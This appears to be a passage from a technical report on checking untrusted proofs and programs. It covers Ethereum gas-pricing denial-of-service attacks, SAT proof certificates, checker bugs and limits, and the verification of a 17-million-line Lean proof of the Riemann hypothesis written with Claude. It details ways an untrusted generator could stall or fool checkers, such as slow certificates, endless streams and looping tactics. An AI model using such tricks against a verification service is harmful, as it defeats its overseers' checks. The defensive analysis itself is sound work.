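The researchers then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and changes programs and, in this case, kept those that used the least gas per second. Each program had around 4,000 instructions and used between 100,000 and 150,000 gas. The search initially favored instructions that had been slow relative to their gas price. Like SlowFuzz, the search only needed to measure the programs.

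Typical transactions ran at about 20 million gas per second on the test machine. The first generation of programs ran at 1.25 million. The slowest, from generation 243, ran at about 107,000, so a block using 9.9 million gas took 93 seconds to check. Ethereum produced a new block about every 13 seconds, so a node would have fallen seven blocks behind in that time.

The programs evolved on one version of the Ethereum software, but they also slowed the others:

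| Ethereum software | Time for 10 million gas of attack code |
|---|---|
| Aleth, used in the search | 94 seconds |
| Geth | 76 seconds |
| Parity | 47 seconds |
| Parity, on a faster machine | 18 seconds |
| Geth, after a fix | 3 seconds |

Perez and Livshits estimated that an attacker could keep ordinary nodes from catching up for about 74 cents per block, at the January 2020 exchange rate. Filling half of each block would have required a higher fee per unit of gas and cost about $11 in total.

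The researchers demonstrated this attack on private networks. They reported it to the Ethereum Foundation on 3 October 2019 and received a $5,000 reward. The attack programs relied mainly on instructions whose prices had already gone up. For example, they used BALANCE repeatedly, even though its price had risen from 20 to 400 gas. Correcting the prices that attackers exploited in 2016 had not made the rest of the table accurate.

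### Repricing since then

Ethereum's records of accounts and contracts grow over time, so lookups get slower and a price that was once right becomes too low. The network raised some lookup prices again in December 2019. In September 2020, Buterin and Swende's *EIP-2929* proposed a larger increase, which took effect in the Berlin upgrade of April 2021.

Under these rules, a transaction pays 2,600 gas the first time it accesses an account and 2,100 the first time it reads a piece of stored data. Accessing the same item again costs 100, because an item that a node has just read should still be in its memory cache. Every node keeps the same list of what the transaction has accessed so far and charges according to that list, since nodes would disagree about the cost if each used its own cache to set the price. In a test on transactions from an Ethereum test network, average gas use rose by about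 2.4%.

Buterin and Swende divided the 20 to 80 seconds reported in *Broken Metre* by three to estimate that the change would reduce the worst case to between 7 and 27 seconds. But those times came from replaying the 2016 attack, whose transactions paid pre-EIP-150 prices, so they don't show the worst case in 2020. The 93-second block is better evidence that prices were still too low, since it used the later prices. Geth's fix had already cut the time for that particular code to about three seconds.

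A single gas total poorly suits a changing workload. Heimbach and Babel (2026), in *EVM Workloads in the Wild*, sampled 3,000 blocks a day throughout 2025 from Ethereum and from Base, a separate network that runs the same kind of code. Writing to storage accounted for 34.9% of the gas that contracts used on Ethereum. On Base, the largest shares were 29.2% for reading from storage and 24.3% for computation. Ethereum's gas limit doubled during the year, and its workload shifted towards computation.

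Heimbach and Babel see this as support for multi-dimensional metering, in which the network measures different resources separately. With one combined limit, an attacker can spend a block's entire allowance on whichever resource is most underpriced, whereas a separate limit for disk reads would let the attacker use up only the disk-read allowance. Doubling the gas limit also makes accurate prices more important. Perez and Livshits found that their attack code's running time rose in proportion to the gas it used, so at the same prices, twice the limit allows a block that takes twice as long to run.

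*An Adaptive Gas Cost Mechanism for Ethereum* proposes charging a contract more when it uses one instruction unusually often compared with past use. This would have caught the 2016 flood of EXTCODESIZE calls. Perez and Livshits doubt that it would stop an attacker who knew the rule, and their own attack code spread its work over several slow instructions. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) recommends that developers treat gas prices as estimates and keep correcting them with measurements. This shortens the time an attacker can exploit any one error, but measurements can reveal an attack only after it has become possible.

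### What a prediction may decide

A service can use predictions safely if they only affect the order of the queue. Suppose two honest checks take 1 and 10 minutes, and a hostile one takes 100 but is predicted to take 30 seconds. If the service starts with the shortest prediction, the hostile check goes first. Without a cap, the honest results arrive after 101 and 111 minutes. With a 15-minute cap, they arrive after 16 and 26. With correct predictions, they would have arrived after 1 and 11, so the error delays each honest user by 15 minutes, which is the most it can. The service also needs to reserve some capacity for the oldest items, or a steady supply of checks with short predictions could keep one with a long prediction waiting forever.

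The predicted checking cost must never raise the limit. Hutter and colleagues mention early work that used predicted running times to choose the time limit for each problem. That makes sense when nobody benefits from misleading the model. But if a rule gives more time to obligations that look harder, an untrusted generator can set its own limit. Ma and colleagues avoid this in training by using one fixed limit for each verifier, regardless of the program.

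A prediction also should not be enough to accept code or a proof, even if it is usually right. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) presents a model that predicts whether Lean will accept a proof, without running Lean. It is right 87.8% of the time and can judge 3.5 proofs a second on one processor. In an experiment that trained another model to write proofs, combining these predictions with the results of the Lean checks that had finished shortened each training step by about 31%. The trained model solved almost as many test problems on its first attempt as a model trained without the predictions. Giving Lean less time, to reach the same scoring speed, produced worse results.

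An occasional wrong score does little harm in training, because the next step can correct it. A service that used these scores to accept proofs would get about 122 of every 1,000 verdicts wrong if its submissions resembled the test set. A generator could then search for false proofs that the predictor scores highly, and the error rate on those would be much higher. The service must therefore treat anything it doesn't check as unknown and, under rejection by default, refuse it. Overestimating the checking cost then no longer helps get a false claim accepted.

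Learning can also help decide when extra proof search is worthwhile. *Learned Interventions in Lean 4 grind* (2026) adds learned components to grind, a tool that searches for proofs in Lean. When grind's normal search fails, the new version tries a limited amount of further search. It proved five theorems that the standard version couldn't, and still proved all the ones it could. The paper suggests a model that would predict when this extra search is worth running. A wrong prediction would waste a bounded amount of work or miss a proof, but it wouldn't make the tool accept a false one.

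### Doubling the time instead of predicting it

A service can get much of the benefit of prediction by trying every check briefly. It gives each obligation one second, stops the ones that haven't finished, and later restarts them with two seconds, then four, then eight, up to the cap. Quick checks finish in the early rounds whatever a predictor would have estimated, so a generator gains nothing by making a slow obligation look quick.

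Even with the restarts, the total time stays within a small multiple of the true runtime. Suppose a check takes 33 seconds. The attempts limited to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds all fail, which uses 63 seconds. The next attempt has a 64-second limit and finishes after 33, for a total of 96 seconds, or 2.9 times the true runtime. If the service has reserved the machine for the full 64 seconds, the total is 127 seconds, or 3.8 times the true runtime.

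This is close to the worst case. If a check takes T seconds, where T > 1, the attempt that succeeds has a limit of less than 2T, and the earlier limits add up to less than that final limit. The total is therefore below 4T even if the final attempt occupies the machine for its full limit, and below 3T if the machine is free as soon as the check finishes. The argument assumes that each restart needs the same amount of work, so it is best to fix the solver's random choices and measure the limits in work units.

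Even a perfect prediction could therefore reduce the machine time for a successful check by at most a factor of three or four. The random forests that Hutter and colleagues tested were typically off by about a factor of three on mixed formulas. A predictor that inaccurate offers little advantage over doubling for choosing how long to run a check. Doubling also doesn't rely on a model that a generator could mislead.

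The cap has to apply to the total time of all attempts, including restarts. With a cap of 600 seconds per attempt, an obligation that never finishes uses 1,023 seconds on the attempts that double from 1 to 512 seconds and then another 600, or 2.7 times the intended limit. A service also needs a total budget for each generator, because someone who sends thousands of slow obligations can use up the solver time available for the early rounds as well.

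## SAT solver certificates: making the producer supply a checkable proof

Like Java's stack maps, the certificates that SAT solvers write leave the search to the generator, but they support much harder claims.

A SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x or not y", each of which needs at least one true entry. If a solver finds values that satisfy the formula, a checker can confirm them in one pass through the clauses. For a million clauses of three entries each, that takes at most three million look-ups.

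Verification usually needs the answer "no", but on its own that answer gives the checker nothing to confirm.

To support a "no", the solver can write out a proof as a list of further clauses. Each new clause must pass a simple check against the clauses before it. The last is the empty clause, which has no entries, so no values can make it true. If every clause passes its check, the original formula has no solution.

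### The same proof in DRAT and LRAT

Solvers write these proofs in two main formats. A DRAT proof lists only the new clauses. An LRAT proof also gives each clause a number and adds hints, which are the numbers of the earlier clauses that justify it. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example with four clauses, shown here in simplified notation:

```
Formula               DRAT proof     LRAT proof
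1: x or y             x              5: x        hints 1, 2
2: x or not y         (empty)        6: (empty)  hints 5, 3, 4
3: not x or y
4: not x or not y
```

The first line of the proof is the claim that x must be true. To test this, the checker assumes that x is false and looks for clauses with only one possibility left. Clause 1 now forces y to be true, which leaves clause 2 with no true entry. This is a contradiction, so the checker adds x as clause 5.

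The second line is the empty clause, so the checker has nothing to assume. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then forces y to be true, and clause 4 fails, so the formula has no solution.

This chain of forced values is called unit propagation. With DRAT, the checker itself has to find the clauses in the chain. That is easy with four clauses, but a real proof may add millions of clauses to a formula that already has millions. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) explains that one line of a proof can require thousands of forced values, and that finding the clauses behind them is the slowest part of checking. Checkers use an index to avoid scanning the whole formula every time, but checking is often still slow.

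An LRAT checker reads the hints in order. For clause 5, it confirms that clause 1 leaves only y and that clause 2 is then false. It never searches, and it rejects the proof if a hint doesn't give the expected result.

Solver developers adopted DRAT because it is easy to write. In 2016, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues expected that writing LRAT directly would slow solvers down and use more memory. Instead, they used drat-trim, a fast but unverified checker, to convert the DRAT proof to LRAT, which a verified checker then checked. A bug in drat-trim therefore could not make the verified checker accept a false result, but someone still had to search for the hints that LRAT includes. The solver CaDiCaL now writes LRAT as it runs, so a service can require LRAT and leave that search to the generator.

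### A small formula with an enormous proof

Hints shorten the check of each line, but they don't reduce the number of lines. The pigeonhole principle shows how large that number can get. Encoding the claim that 11 pigeons fit into 10 holes with no sharing takes one variable for each pigeon-hole pair, or 110 variables. Eleven clauses put each pigeon in at least one hole. For each hole, another 55 clauses prevent any two pigeons from sharing it. The total is 561 clauses, in a file of a few kilobytes.

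Haken's theorem rules out short resolution proofs for this family of formulas. Proof systems that can add inequalities have short proofs for them, because adding the constraints shows that 11 pigeons need at least 11 places and 10 holes provide at most 10.

Clauses can also express a short proof if the proof may introduce new variables. Stephen Cook published one in 1976. It starts by assuming that the 11 pigeons fit into the 10 holes, then removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in the last hole, it moves to the hole the last pigeon left, so 10 pigeons now fit into 9 holes. Repeating this step leads to two pigeons in one hole, which the clauses directly forbid.

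At each stage, the proof defines a new variable for each remaining pigeon-hole pair, 330 across all stages. It then derives the pigeonhole clauses for the smaller problem. Each clause takes one or two lines, so the whole proof has fewer than 4,000 lines.

A new definition doesn't follow from the formula, so the check described above would reject it. DRAT and LRAT accept it under a broader rule called RAT (resolution asymmetric tautology), which allows clauses that can't turn a solvable formula into an unsolvable one. The proof specifies one entry of the new clause, say p. For every existing clause that contains "not p", the checker confirms by propagation that either the new clause or the rest of the existing clause must be true.

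This check ensures that a solvable formula stays solvable. If a solution makes the new clause false, changing p to true makes it true. The change can only make clauses false if they contain "not p", and the check has shown that each of those has another true entry. If p is a new variable, no existing clause contains "not p", so the first clause of its definition passes immediately.

The short pigeonhole proof is therefore a valid certificate in both formats, but a solver that relies on resolution won't find it. A generator that uses Cook's argument can write the short proof directly, while one that runs an ordinary solver may submit an enormous file for the same formula. The service can't predict from the formula which it will receive.

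### Two hundred terabytes

The best-known giant certificate is for a problem about Pythagorean triples, whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 for which a² + b² = c². *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that however the natural numbers are divided into two groups, at least one group contains such a triple. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a DRAT proof of almost 200 TB.

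A second team rebuilt the proof, added hints and checked it with a verified checker, as *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports. The hints were in GRIT, a forerunner of LRAT without the RAT rule. The work consisted of a million separate cases:

| Stage | Processor time | Size of the proof afterwards | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| solving again | 508 days | 175 TB | 237 MB |
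| adding hints | 871 days | 389 TB | 1.59 GB |
| verified checking | 2,608 days | 389 TB | 67 MB |

Checking took five times as long as solving, even though the checker didn't have to search. This was partly because the checker was slow, and later checkers are much faster. But the hints also more than doubled the size of the proof, to 389 TB, which would take 36 days to send at one gigabit per second.

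Heule and colleagues also published a compressed certificate of 68 GB, from which anyone could reconstruct the full DRAT proof. Reconstruction puts most of the work back on the person who wants to check the proof. Szeider (2026) reports in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* that the project's link to the file was dead in August 2026.

Szeider's tool, lrat-catcher, avoids storing such a certificate. It passes each part of the proof to a verified checker while the solver is still running, and turns a successful check into a Lean theorem. It processed 174 TB of certificates for the empty hexagon problem in geometry without writing any of them to disk. The checker keeps only clauses that the proof hasn't yet deleted, so a certificate of around 500 GB needed less than 4 GB of memory.

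Streaming saves storage, but the checker still has to process every line. On a 276 MB certificate, lrat-catcher used about 15 times as much processor time as lrat_isa, the fastest verified checker in Szeider's comparison. Streaming also doesn't keep the proof, so anyone who wants to check the result later has to run the solver again.

### Checking the checkers

Certificates remove the need to trust the solver, but the checker can have bugs too. Philipp found three unverified checkers that accept false proofs that a formula has no solution. One formula consists of "x or y" and "not x or y", so setting y to true satisfies it. A checker called lrat-check still accepted a one-line proof that added the empty clause with no hints.

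A verified checker comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula has no solution. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues built two in 2016, using the proof assistants Coq and ACL2. Philipp had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, write all the code and proofs for new ones. A human reviewed only the specifications.

For LRAT, the agents produced a reference checker in the proof assistant Isabelle and a faster one in Rust, which they verified with Verus. The farm (Philipp's name for the whole system) certified all 206 test proofs, which totalled 21 GB, with the largest at 4.6 GB. Philipp timed the faster checker on the 65 proofs of at least 10 MB. On one thread, it matched lrat-trim, a fast unverified checker, and with eight threads it took 0.38 times as long. It was about twelve times as fast as lrat-check and, on the 29 proofs of up to 150 MB, about eight times as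 fast as cake_lpr, an earlier verified checker.

All these timings come from one laptop that was also running other work, and Philipp calls them indicative. The comparison with cake_lpr is also uneven because cake_lpr's guarantee extends to the machine code that the processor runs, whereas the new checker relies on the ordinary Rust compiler to translate its code correctly.

The results still suggest that a service can now use a checker that is both verified and fast. The gain from eight threads is less useful to a busy service. If all eight are fully occupied, checking one certificate takes about three times as much processor time (8 × 0.38), so it might be better to check eight certificates at the same time.

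A soundness proof doesn't guarantee availability. Philipp points out that a checker could contain a hidden trigger that makes it reject valid certificates, and the theorem would still hold. The theorem also sets no limit on running time. The fast checker normally checks lines in parallel, but it checks them in sequence if it finds a RAT step, an unknown clause number or certain other irregularities. An untrusted generator can therefore force sequential checking with a single line, much as it can choose Java's old verifier with a version number. Philipp doesn't report how much time this would add.

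Certificates can also take longer to check than to produce. Philipp extended Z3 to write a certificate for each query that Verus sends it, and the farm certified all 3,726 queries from 20 packages of Rust code. Certifying them took 1,345 seconds in total, about as long as running Verus, which took 1,405. For one package, though, certifying took 545 seconds and running Verus took 75. Those times include an extra check on part of Verus's translation, and Philipp gives them as upper bounds because the machine was also doing other work.

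Even a perfect checker confirms only that a proof is valid for the formula it receives. Sundance, the small SMT solver described earlier, ignored commands that withdraw an assumption. Given a script that assumed x = 1, withdrew that and then assumed x = 2, it reported a contradiction and wrote a proof. Philipp's verified checker correctly accepted the proof, because x can't equal both 1 and 2. But the script never made both assumptions at once. A service should therefore build the formula itself from the submitted program and never accept the generator's version.

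### Limits on a certificate

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that puts fixed limits on certificates from AI agents. In one group of tasks, the agent receives a digital circuit and must prove that the circuit's "bad" output can't turn on within a given number of time steps. One circuit controls a queue with 10 to 12 places, and the proof must cover 28 to 32 steps. The benchmark turns the circuit into a formula with a copy of the circuit's variables for each moment, and the agent submits a DRAT proof that the formula has no solution.

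The benchmark sets these limits:

| Resource | Limit |
|---|---|
| size of the proof file | 16,777,216 bytes (16 MiB) |
| one run of drat-trim | 180 seconds |
| whole attempt, including the check | 600 seconds |
| processor cores | 2 |
| memory | 2,048 MiB |
| disk space | 2,048 MiB |

The benchmark accepts a proof only if drat-trim finishes normally and prints "s VERIFIED". A timeout ends the attempt with no retry, so an unknown result counts as a failure. The 600-second limit covers the agent's own work and the upload as well as the check. An agent whose proof takes 150 seconds to check must submit it within the first 450, which gives it a reason to look for a proof that is quick to check.

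Models can still do useful work within these limits. On an enlarged set of 16 DRAT tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 12 on average and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra passed 4.3. Terra's average rose to 8.7 when it received a study guide that Sol had written from its attempts at other kinds of proof task.

The limits would still reject many ordinary certificates. Philipp's largest proof is about 270 times the permitted size, and nearly a third of the proofs in that collection are at least 10 MB. DRAT versions would be smaller because they have no hints, but the larger ones would probably still exceed 16 MiB.

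The benchmark uses the version of drat-trim in which Philipp found a bug. That version reads a number with a leading zero as base eight, so it can mistake variable 10 for variable 8. The bug can't lead to a false result here because every circuit in the benchmark is safe. A service that doesn't know the right answer in advance would need a checker without such bugs.

A byte limit alone wouldn't control how long a DRAT check takes, because checking a short line can require a long search. The separate 180-second limit caps the time. An LRAT checker could instead count the clause entries it reads, as the eBPF verifier counts instructions.

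Such a count would be necessary even with LRAT's hints, because at each RAT step the Coq checker by Cruz-Filipe and colleagues goes through every current clause to find those that contain "not p". A line that adds a new variable as a clause of its own is always valid and takes about 20 bytes, so a 16 MiB file has room for some 800,000 of them. If the formula has a million clauses, the checker visits clauses at least 800 billion times, which takes more than two hours at 100 million visits a second.

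This calculation follows from the format, and nobody has reported such an attack. A checker can avoid the scans by keeping a list of where each variable occurs. A service could also refuse RAT steps, but it would then lose the short pigeonhole proof.

Streaming needs its own limits, because a valid stream doesn't have to end. A generator can keep adding copies of clause 1 forever, each with clause 1 as its hint. Every line passes the check, but none brings the proof closer to the empty clause. If the generator never deletes the copies, they also fill the checker's memory, since Szeider's low memory figures depend on the deletions in the proof. A generator can also tie up the checker by sending lines slowly. The service therefore has to cap total bytes, memory and waiting time.

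When a certificate reaches any of these limits, the service has to refuse it, however many of its lines have passed the check. A proof establishes nothing about whether the formula has a solution if it lacks the empty clause or any step the empty clause depends on. Philipp's version of Z3 marks any step it can't justify as a "hole", and the checkers always reject holes.

A large proof can also be incomplete because cases are missing. The Pythagorean triples proof covers a million cases, and a service that received only 999,999 of them would have no proof of the theorem. The service also has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility, which took 12 minutes for that proof.

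Counting bytes or clause entries works because every step in these formats is simple. It gives much less protection for a Lean proof, where one short line can require a long computation.

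## The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis: 17 million lines to check

People write both mathematics and software in Lean. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops the language, describes an AI that converted the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Lean accepts the result of a computation as a step in a proof, so one short line can take a long time to check. In November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI model published a Lean proof so long that it tested how much Lean's checkers could handle.

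### From source to proof term

Lean processes a proof in two stages. The first, elaboration, turns the author's text into a proof term, an expression with every detail filled in. In the second, a small program called the kernel checks that the term proves the stated theorem.

For example, suppose the theorem is "if p and q hold, then q and p hold". The author can leave the work to a tactic, a program that searches for a proof during elaboration. The tactic might produce this term, shown in simplified notation:

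```
given h, return (second part of h, first part of h)
```

Here h is evidence for "p and q". The kernel confirms that the second part of h is evidence for q and the first part is evidence for p, so the pair is evidence for "q and p". This check doesn't depend on how the tactic found the term, so if a bug in the tactic produces a wrong term, the kernel rejects it.

The two stages can take very different amounts of work. A tactic can search for an hour and produce a term of ten symbols, or it can run a short loop that produces a term of a billion symbols.

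Elaboration also runs code from the submission. Lean FRO's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that tactics can perform arbitrary actions, so building a stranger's proof is as risky as running a stranger's program. The guide recommends different precautions for honest and malicious proofs, and it treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

### Proof by computation

The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal. For example, an author can prove that 1 + 1 = 2 by writing `rfl`, which means that both sides are the same. The kernel computes the left side, gets 2 and accepts the proof.

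The tactic `decide` extends this to any question for which Lean has a yes-or-no procedure, such as whether 2 + 2 differs from 5. Lean runs the procedure and uses a "yes" as the proof. Ordinary `decide` runs it twice, once during elaboration and once in the kernel, while `decide +kernel` skips the first run. An LRAT certificate lists the clauses the checker must read at each step, but `decide` only gives the kernel a program to run, which can be extremely slow.

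The Ackermann function is a standard example of a short definition that leads to an enormous computation:

```
A(0, n)         = n + 1
A(m + 1, 0)     = A(m, 1)
A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))
```

Each increase in m makes the function grow much faster:

| m | A(m, n) | A(m, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n + 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2n + 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 2^(n + 3) − 3 | 29 |
| 4 | a tower of powers of 2, minus 3 | 2^65536 − 3, a number with 19,729 digits |

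A(4, 2) is odd, so a generator could submit that as a theorem with a one-line proof:

```
theorem: A(4, 2) is odd
proof:   by decide +kernel
```

The theorem is true, and the kernel would accept the proof if it could finish the computation. But the definition builds numbers only by adding one, so reaching the answer takes about 2^65536 additions. A computer that had done a billion billion additions a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36 of them. The kernel has fast routines for arithmetic on large numbers, but they don't help because the definition never multiplies or adds large numbers. The kernel therefore runs until it reaches a limit or uses up the machine's memory.

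The same theorem also has a longer proof that Lean can check almost instantly. A(4, 2) equals A(3, A(4, 1)) by the third line of the definition. The table shows that A(3, n) is always a power of two minus three, and therefore odd. An author can prove this for every n by induction in a few lines, then apply it without computing A(4, 1).

Lean also offers `decide +native`, which runs the procedure as compiled code. This is often much faster, but the proof then depends on an extra axiom that the compiler's answer is right. Lean FRO's external checkers can't check such proofs because they have no access to the compiler. Compiled code wouldn't make the Ackermann computation feasible either.

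### Which limits apply at each stage

Lean measures elaboration work in heartbeats, each equal to a thousand small memory allocations. By default, it stops any single command after 200,000 heartbeats. The same setting limits the kernel when it checks a term during the build.

Lean measures work in heartbeats, but as in Dafny and Verus, untrusted source can override the default limit. A line in the source file can raise the limit, or remove it by setting it to zero. The limit also works only if the running code regularly checks the count. Lean's own tactics do this, but a submission can define a tactic that loops forever without checking.

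Rechecking the finished proof avoids the first problem. An exported proof contains definitions, theorems and proof terms, but not the author's settings, so only the person running the checker can change its limits:

| Stage | Limit | Who can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | 200,000 heartbeats per command by default | the author of the source |
| Kernel during the build | the same setting | the author of the source |
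| lean4checker and Comparator | no time or memory limit in their instructions | the operator has to add one |
| lean4lean | a limit on steps | the person running it |

The last two rows cover two separate checking tools, lean4checker and lean4lean. lean4checker reads the files that a build produces and runs their proofs through the official kernel again. lean4lean is an independent kernel written in Lean itself. Other kernels include nanoda, which is written in Rust, and Lean FRO runs a public site that compares them. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a bug in one kernel is unlikely to appear in another, so agreement between them is stronger evidence. Each additional kernel requires another full check, with its own speed and limits.

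### Comparator

Lean FRO recommends its strictest tool, Comparator, when someone might try to cheat, as in proof competitions with large rewards. According to Lean FRO's *About*, Comparator was less than six months old when the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared.

The service first writes its own file, the challenge, which states the theorem without a proof. The generator supplies a second file, the solution, with the same theorem and a proof. Lean FRO's *Comparator* describes what happens next:

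1. Comparator builds the challenge and exports the result as plain data.
2. It builds and exports the solution in the same way.
3. It confirms that both files state the same theorem and that every definition used in the statement matches.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It runs the solution's exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the operator wants, through nanoda as well.

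Comparator builds and exports the solution inside a sandbox, which stops the submitted code from changing files outside the project's build directory. Any tactics in the solution run in the sandbox, before the final check. The export contains no code to run, so the kernel can process it outside the sandbox.

This protects soundness and the operator's machine, but Comparator has no settings to limit time or memory. Its settings cover the files, theorem names, permitted axioms and whether to use nanoda. A tactic that never stops would therefore keep Comparator waiting forever at step 2, and one that kept writing to the build directory could fill the disk.

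An operator can add the missing memory and time limits to the whole process with `systemd-run`, the Linux command that Comparator's instructions already use to start it. Limits on the sandbox alone would not cover the kernel check in step 5, where the Ackermann proof would use excessive time or memory.

Comparator can also skip building the solution if the operator has a complete set of built files from elsewhere. This avoids elaboration but still requires the export and the kernel check.

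### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, says that every zero of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, has a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeta function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof also covers a generalisation to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

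The proof consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Alpöge distributed it in 14 compressed archives, without a conventional paper. He acknowledged that it used mathematics outside his field that he didn't fully understand.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* estimates that the proof's 17 million lines were probably more Lean code than people had ever written. *Lean FRO*, a page by Lean FRO's parent organisation, Convergent Research, says Lean FRO's target is infrastructure for million-line proofs. In July 2026, someone submitted a 1.2-million-line proof to a public Lean leaderboard, but Alpöge's was more than 14 times as long.

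Alpöge's proof was an honest submission, and none of the accounts suggests that he wanted to overload anyone's machine. But it was too long for anyone to check by reading if their machine couldn't handle it.

### Checking in parallel

A year earlier, Jason Rute (2025) had already asked how anyone could verify large AI-written proofs, in an online discussion among Lean users titled *Checking large AI generated projects*. One of the tools he recommended, SafeVerify, could handle only a single file at that time.

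In the same discussion, Mario Carneiro, the creator of lean4lean, explained how to divide the work. A checker can test one module on the assumption that the modules it imports are correct. If every module passes, and the checks cover all the imports down to material that someone has already verified, the whole proof is correct.

This lets a service spread 175,187 checks over many machines. The first build is harder to spread because Lean can't build a module until it has built that module's imports. But once all the built files exist, the checks can run in any order.

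Checking each module separately adds some work, because each check loads the module's imports again. If loading took one second per module, it would add almost 49 hours of processor time, or about 46 minutes on a machine with 64 processors. A checker that processes the whole export in one run avoids the repeated loading but has to keep track of everything at once.

### Who checked the proof, and how long it took

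The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics, was the only library that Alpöge's code directly imported. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the joint statement, which Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed. The communities checked an export of the proof with Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers, so that no code from the submission could interfere with the check.

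unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that dozens of people had rebuilt the proof without errors by then. The build therefore took no more than about a day on their machines, an average of at least two modules a second.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* and *Гипотеза Римана*, an article from the technology site iXBT, describe its state on 22 November:

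| Check | State on 22 November | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Build of all 175,187 modules | no errors | |
| Official kernel, module by module | all passed | |
| lean4lean, module by module | all passed | |
| nanoda, whole export | accepted | 27 min 42 s |
| con-leche, whole export | accepted | 3 min 15 s |
| Official kernel, whole export | still running | |
| End-to-end check | still running | |

The two times come from HeadTopics, a news aggregator that doesn't name the hardware. ENTER.CO gives the size of the export as more than 61.5 GB, so nanoda would have processed about 37 MB a second and con-leche about 315 MB. The second rate probably required many processors, a more compact file or both. Nobody can calculate what either run cost without knowing how many processors it used.

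If both checkers ran on the same machine, con-leche was about eight and a half times as fast. A ten-minute limit would then have let con-leche accept the proof but stopped the other checker before it finished.

Mint reports that con-leche and another checker, con-ron, have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. ENTER.CO says this of nanoda and con-leche, but Mint's version follows the joint statement more closely. Both accounts include con-leche, the fastest checker in the table, so it had a soundness proof, as did Philipp's fast LRAT checker.

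In a separate check, Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, also built all the modules, and nanoda accepted 1,484,729 declarations (Lean's term for individual definitions, theorems and similar items), TecnoAndroid reports. He found that the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to Báo Mới's *AI hỗ trợ giải bài toán 167 năm* (2026).

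The checkers also had to confirm that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a definition of it, and both Comparator and con-leche showed that Alpöge's theorem matched. To find out what the code was supposed to prove, a person therefore only needed to trust or inspect the definitions behind one short statement, rather than read 17 million lines.

The export was large but manageable. Sending it at one gigabit per second would take just over eight minutes, compared with 36 days for the Pythagorean triples proof with hints. Checking the proof also probably took little work relative to producing it, since Alpöge and Claude worked on the problem for about six weeks and nanoda finished in under half an hour. The submission was difficult because of its total size and because any service that accepted only the source had to run the build first.

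A service could avoid the build by requiring the generator to supply the export. ENTER.CO reports that a rebuild on an isolated machine reproduced Alpöge's export byte for byte, so the build can give the same result on different machines. The service would still have to write its own challenge and compare the statement with it, but it wouldn't have to run any of the submitted tactics.

The response also depended on the fame of the problem. Within a day, dozens of people were willing to use their own machines to check the proof. A verification service can't expect such help with a 17-million-line proof about billing software.

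### Confidence before the last check finished

When the communities declared full confidence on 21 November, the official kernel hadn't finished checking the whole export in one run, and the end-to-end check was also incomplete. Their confidence was reasonable because the same kernel had accepted every module separately, and Carneiro's argument shows why those results combine. Two other checkers had accepted the whole export.

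The results of the two unfinished checks were still unknown. If one of these had been the only check run, the proof would have been rejected by default. With several sound checkers, one complete acceptance establishes the theorem, and the others protect against bugs in the checker that accepted it.

lean4lean came closer to causing a false alarm. HeadTopics reports that five modules reached its step limit on the first attempt. Sutherland raised the limit and ran them again, and all five passed.

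Five modules out of 175,187 is about 0.003%, but a theorem depends on every module in its chain of reasoning, so one module with an unknown result can leave it unproved. With lean4lean as the only checker and a fixed limit, a service would have refused a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis if its main theorem depended on any of those five modules.

This also shows why a limit that suits one module may not suit a large collection. Suppose that each honestly written module has a 0.003% chance of exceeding the limit, independently of the others. Every module would pass 99.7% of the time in a project of 100 modules, but less than 1% of the time in a project of 175,187. A large project may therefore need a higher limit per module, or its author may have to find and rewrite the few slow modules before submitting.

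### The same theorem in 76,000 lines

In his announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge predicted that the argument would be "massively simplified, likely immediately". On 25 November, five days after the release, a team at Anthropic published a 76,000-line version, less than half of one percent of the original length.

The theorem hadn't become any easier in those five days. Most of the 17 million lines came from how the proof was first written, and the hypothesis didn't require them. Rewriting a proof can also reduce the work needed to check it, as the two proofs about A(4, 2) show. A service can therefore refuse a proof that takes too much work to check and ask for one that takes less, subject to its resubmission rules, without deciding that the theorem has no proof it can check.

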